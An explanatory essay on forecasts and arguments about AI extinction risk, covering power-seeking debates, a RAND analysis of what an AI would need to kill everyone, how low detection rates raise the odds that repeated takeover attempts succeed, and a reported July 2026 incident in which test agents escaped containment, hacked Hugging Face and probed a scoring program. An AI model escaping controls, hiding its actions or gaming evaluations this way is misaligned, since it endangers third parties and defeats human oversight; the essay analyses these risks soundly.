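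In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics and the concerned group hardly changed their forecasts. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well and the median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project.

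The arrival of powerful AI does not explain the gap either. FRI defined it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance of happening by 2100, slightly more than the 88% of the concerned group. Dividing each group's risk by its own figure for arrival gives a rough estimate of the danger once such AI exists:

$$\frac{0.12\%}{0.90} \approx 0.13\% \qquad\qquad \frac{20\%}{0.88} \approx 23\%$$

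The two groups are still about 170-fold apart.

FRI's concerned group and sceptics did disagree about when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median forecast was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics evidently expected a system that outperforms people at nearly all paid mental work to remain under human direction for centuries. Some thought that physical abilities would matter a great deal, or that many less common tasks would still require people.

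The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. These outcomes include more than extinction, so the groups may still disagree about whether humanity would survive. But the closer forecasts suggest that part of the dispute is about how fast the world can change. The sceptics started from the observation that it usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

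FRI also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the groups' views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Progress on most capabilities and the economic effects of AI were not strong candidates for narrowing the gap, so the rapid gains in mathematics and coding since 2023 should have changed few minds about extinction. The groups differed more over whether AI systems would often develop lethal goals, whether killing everyone would stay difficult, and how well society would respond.

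### Would an AI seek that much power?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the most pessimistic answer in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train a network until its behaviour scores well rather than writing its goals, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they ended up with a taste for sweetness, which they now satisfy with artificial sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI trained by anything like current methods would likewise end up with aims that nobody chose. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, so they think people would die because they were in the way, even if the AI didn't hate them.

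*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that human extinction is a predictable result of building superintelligence, even though it is hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares think a later arrival helps only if people use the time to stop development or to learn something fundamental, and they want an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

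In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this reasoning conflates several claims. Power might help an AI achieve its goals, but it doesn't follow that the AI would pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI's goals could be slightly wrong in many ways without leading it to treat humanity as an acceptable sacrifice.

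He grants that training has produced odd goals in simple systems. One program that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. But he thinks language models are different because they understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

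However, a model's good answer in text is weak evidence of how it will behave, as robot tests by Bhamidipaty and colleagues showed. Thorstad's logical point still holds, because a model that brings a toddler a knife is still very far from seeking control of the world.

Thorstad has separately argued against the idea that AI will improve itself explosively. He cites some of the same obstacles as Cunningham and colleagues, and adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in fields such as chess and weather forecasting. If he is right, people would have longer to notice problems and respond, which bears most on Carlsmith's fifth premise. Slower progress would not remove the risk, because Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on an explosion.

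In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count on AI being adopted slowly outside the laboratory. New methods have to become useful products, and organisations have to change how they work, which took decades with electricity. They distinguish intelligence from power and argue that people can limit an AI's power without perfecting its goals, for instance by auditing it, restricting its access and adding ways to shut it off. They also argue that a system that pursued its instructions with no common sense would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one.

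Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. By July 2026, FRI thought that AI had matched superforecasters, so the forecasting prediction may soon be tested. If that prediction fails, it would weaken the essay's claim that human abilities are already near a ceiling in such fields, but the argument about slow adoption would still hold.

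### What the present limits would stop

In 2025 a team at the research organisation RAND studied whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and scattered. A disaster that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

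The team examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate damage to the climate. It concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but it could not rule out extinction from the other two. Either would be immensely hard to carry out and could not happen by accident. The team thought an attempt would fail unless the AI had extinction as an objective, controlled the relevant physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and could keep operating after society had collapsed.

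Weak physical skill matters most for the last of these. Before a collapse, an AI could act through people. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and threats as ways to get human labour, and Soares notes that anyone with an internet connection can hire people for physical jobs without meeting them. An AI therefore doesn't need its own industry to gain great power. But people also run the power stations and repair the data centres. An AI that killed them before robots could do that work would soon stop running, and could not kill the communities that had isolated themselves. An AI that valued its own continued operation would have a strong reason to keep people alive until robots could replace them.

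This protection could end sooner than the present state of robotics suggests. RAND warns in a separate paper that millions of robots already in use could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. An update can't improve the robots' hands, though. If Brooks is right that nobody has built fingers durable enough for industrial work, the protection will last until somebody does. Soares thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would avoid the problem by designing new kinds of machinery, and would need human help only to start. Carlsmith found it harder to construct takeover scenarios without such technology, and pointed out that developing it may require laboratories, workers and time.

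Unreliability on long plans is a weaker barrier, because an AI may be able to try more than once. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and that people notice a failed attempt with probability *d* and then stop all further ones. With no other limit on the number of attempts, the chance that one eventually succeeds is

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,d}$$

Suppose an AI keeps attempting a plan until it succeeds or people notice a failure and stop it. If each attempt works 1% of the time and people notice half of the failures, the AI has about a 2% chance of eventually succeeding. If they notice only one failure in a hundred, the chance is about 50%. An unreliable AI is therefore dangerous mainly when nobody is watching it closely. Unreliability is also the limit that is shrinking fastest, since METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, have been doubling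 every few months. However, METR's tasks don't include opponents who are trying to make the plan fail.

Poor judgement will probably last longer. An AI trying to take power from people would face opponents who adapt, with no test suite to run beforehand and little chance to practise. METR found some models' designs for new evaluations useless, and those models would probably be bad at taking power too. However, poor judgement wouldn't stop an AI from trying, and could lead it to try too early, which would be harmful but would give people a warning.

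Some scenarios don't require an AI to plan anything. In what researchers call gradual disempowerment, companies and governments hand over one decision after another because AI is cheaper or faster, until people can no longer take back control. An AI's bad judgement slows this only if the people delegating to it notice. People could also use AI to attack other people, choosing the goal, making the plan and doing the physical work themselves.

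| Scenario | Weak physical skill | Unreliable long plans | Poor judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and continues alone | Blocks it until machines can replace workers | Delays it | Delays it |
| AI takes control and keeps people working | Little effect | Delays it, if people notice failures | Delays it, but may cause early attempts |
| People gradually hand over control | Slows it in physical work | Slows it | Little effect if people don't notice |
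| People use AI for a mass attack | Little effect | Little effect if people run the plan | Little effect if people decide |

For the next few years, the limits protect people better against extinction than against a loss of control or a catastrophe with survivors. A date for AGI can mislead most about the scenario in the first row, because several definitions of AGI leave out physical work. An AI could meet those definitions years before it could survive without people.

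### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents escaped a controlled test and attacked a real company. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, on systems supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

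METR and the research group Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). METR counted about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were trying to do well on the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, while METR later concluded that they mainly aimed to understand how the scoring program worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Nobody has reported that the agents aimed to harm people or keep themselves running.

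In Thorstad's terms, the attack is good evidence that AI agents will sometimes pursue a modest form of power, access to other people's computers, because it helps with an unrelated goal, but it is not evidence that they would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. The agents partly met one of RAND's four requirements by showing some ability to hide their actions, but they did not aim at extinction, control dangerous physical systems or show that they could operate without people. The damage was also far less than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

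The attack is better evidence about *d*, the chance that people notice. The agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* adds that the behaviour had first appeared in May, and that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on monitoring and restricted access, and both failed here inside a company with strong reasons to get them right. They could fairly answer that better security is an ordinary engineering problem, and that the company did regain control.

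According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's account of how the behaviour developed over the two months before. The attack is also a poor guide to what released products would do, because the safeguards were reduced.

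In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack a major warning shot and feared it might be the last. Years earlier, Carlsmith and Soares had argued about whether people would act on such warnings. Carlsmith expected a vivid disaster to bring research bans and international agreements, and pointed to the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl. Soares expected people to waste any warning, as he thought they had done with the coronavirus pandemic. OpenAI strengthened its controls and twice paused some of its training, but still released a new flagship model in November. So far this response looks more like what Soares predicted, though the attack killed nobody and Carlsmith had in mind a disaster that killed millions.
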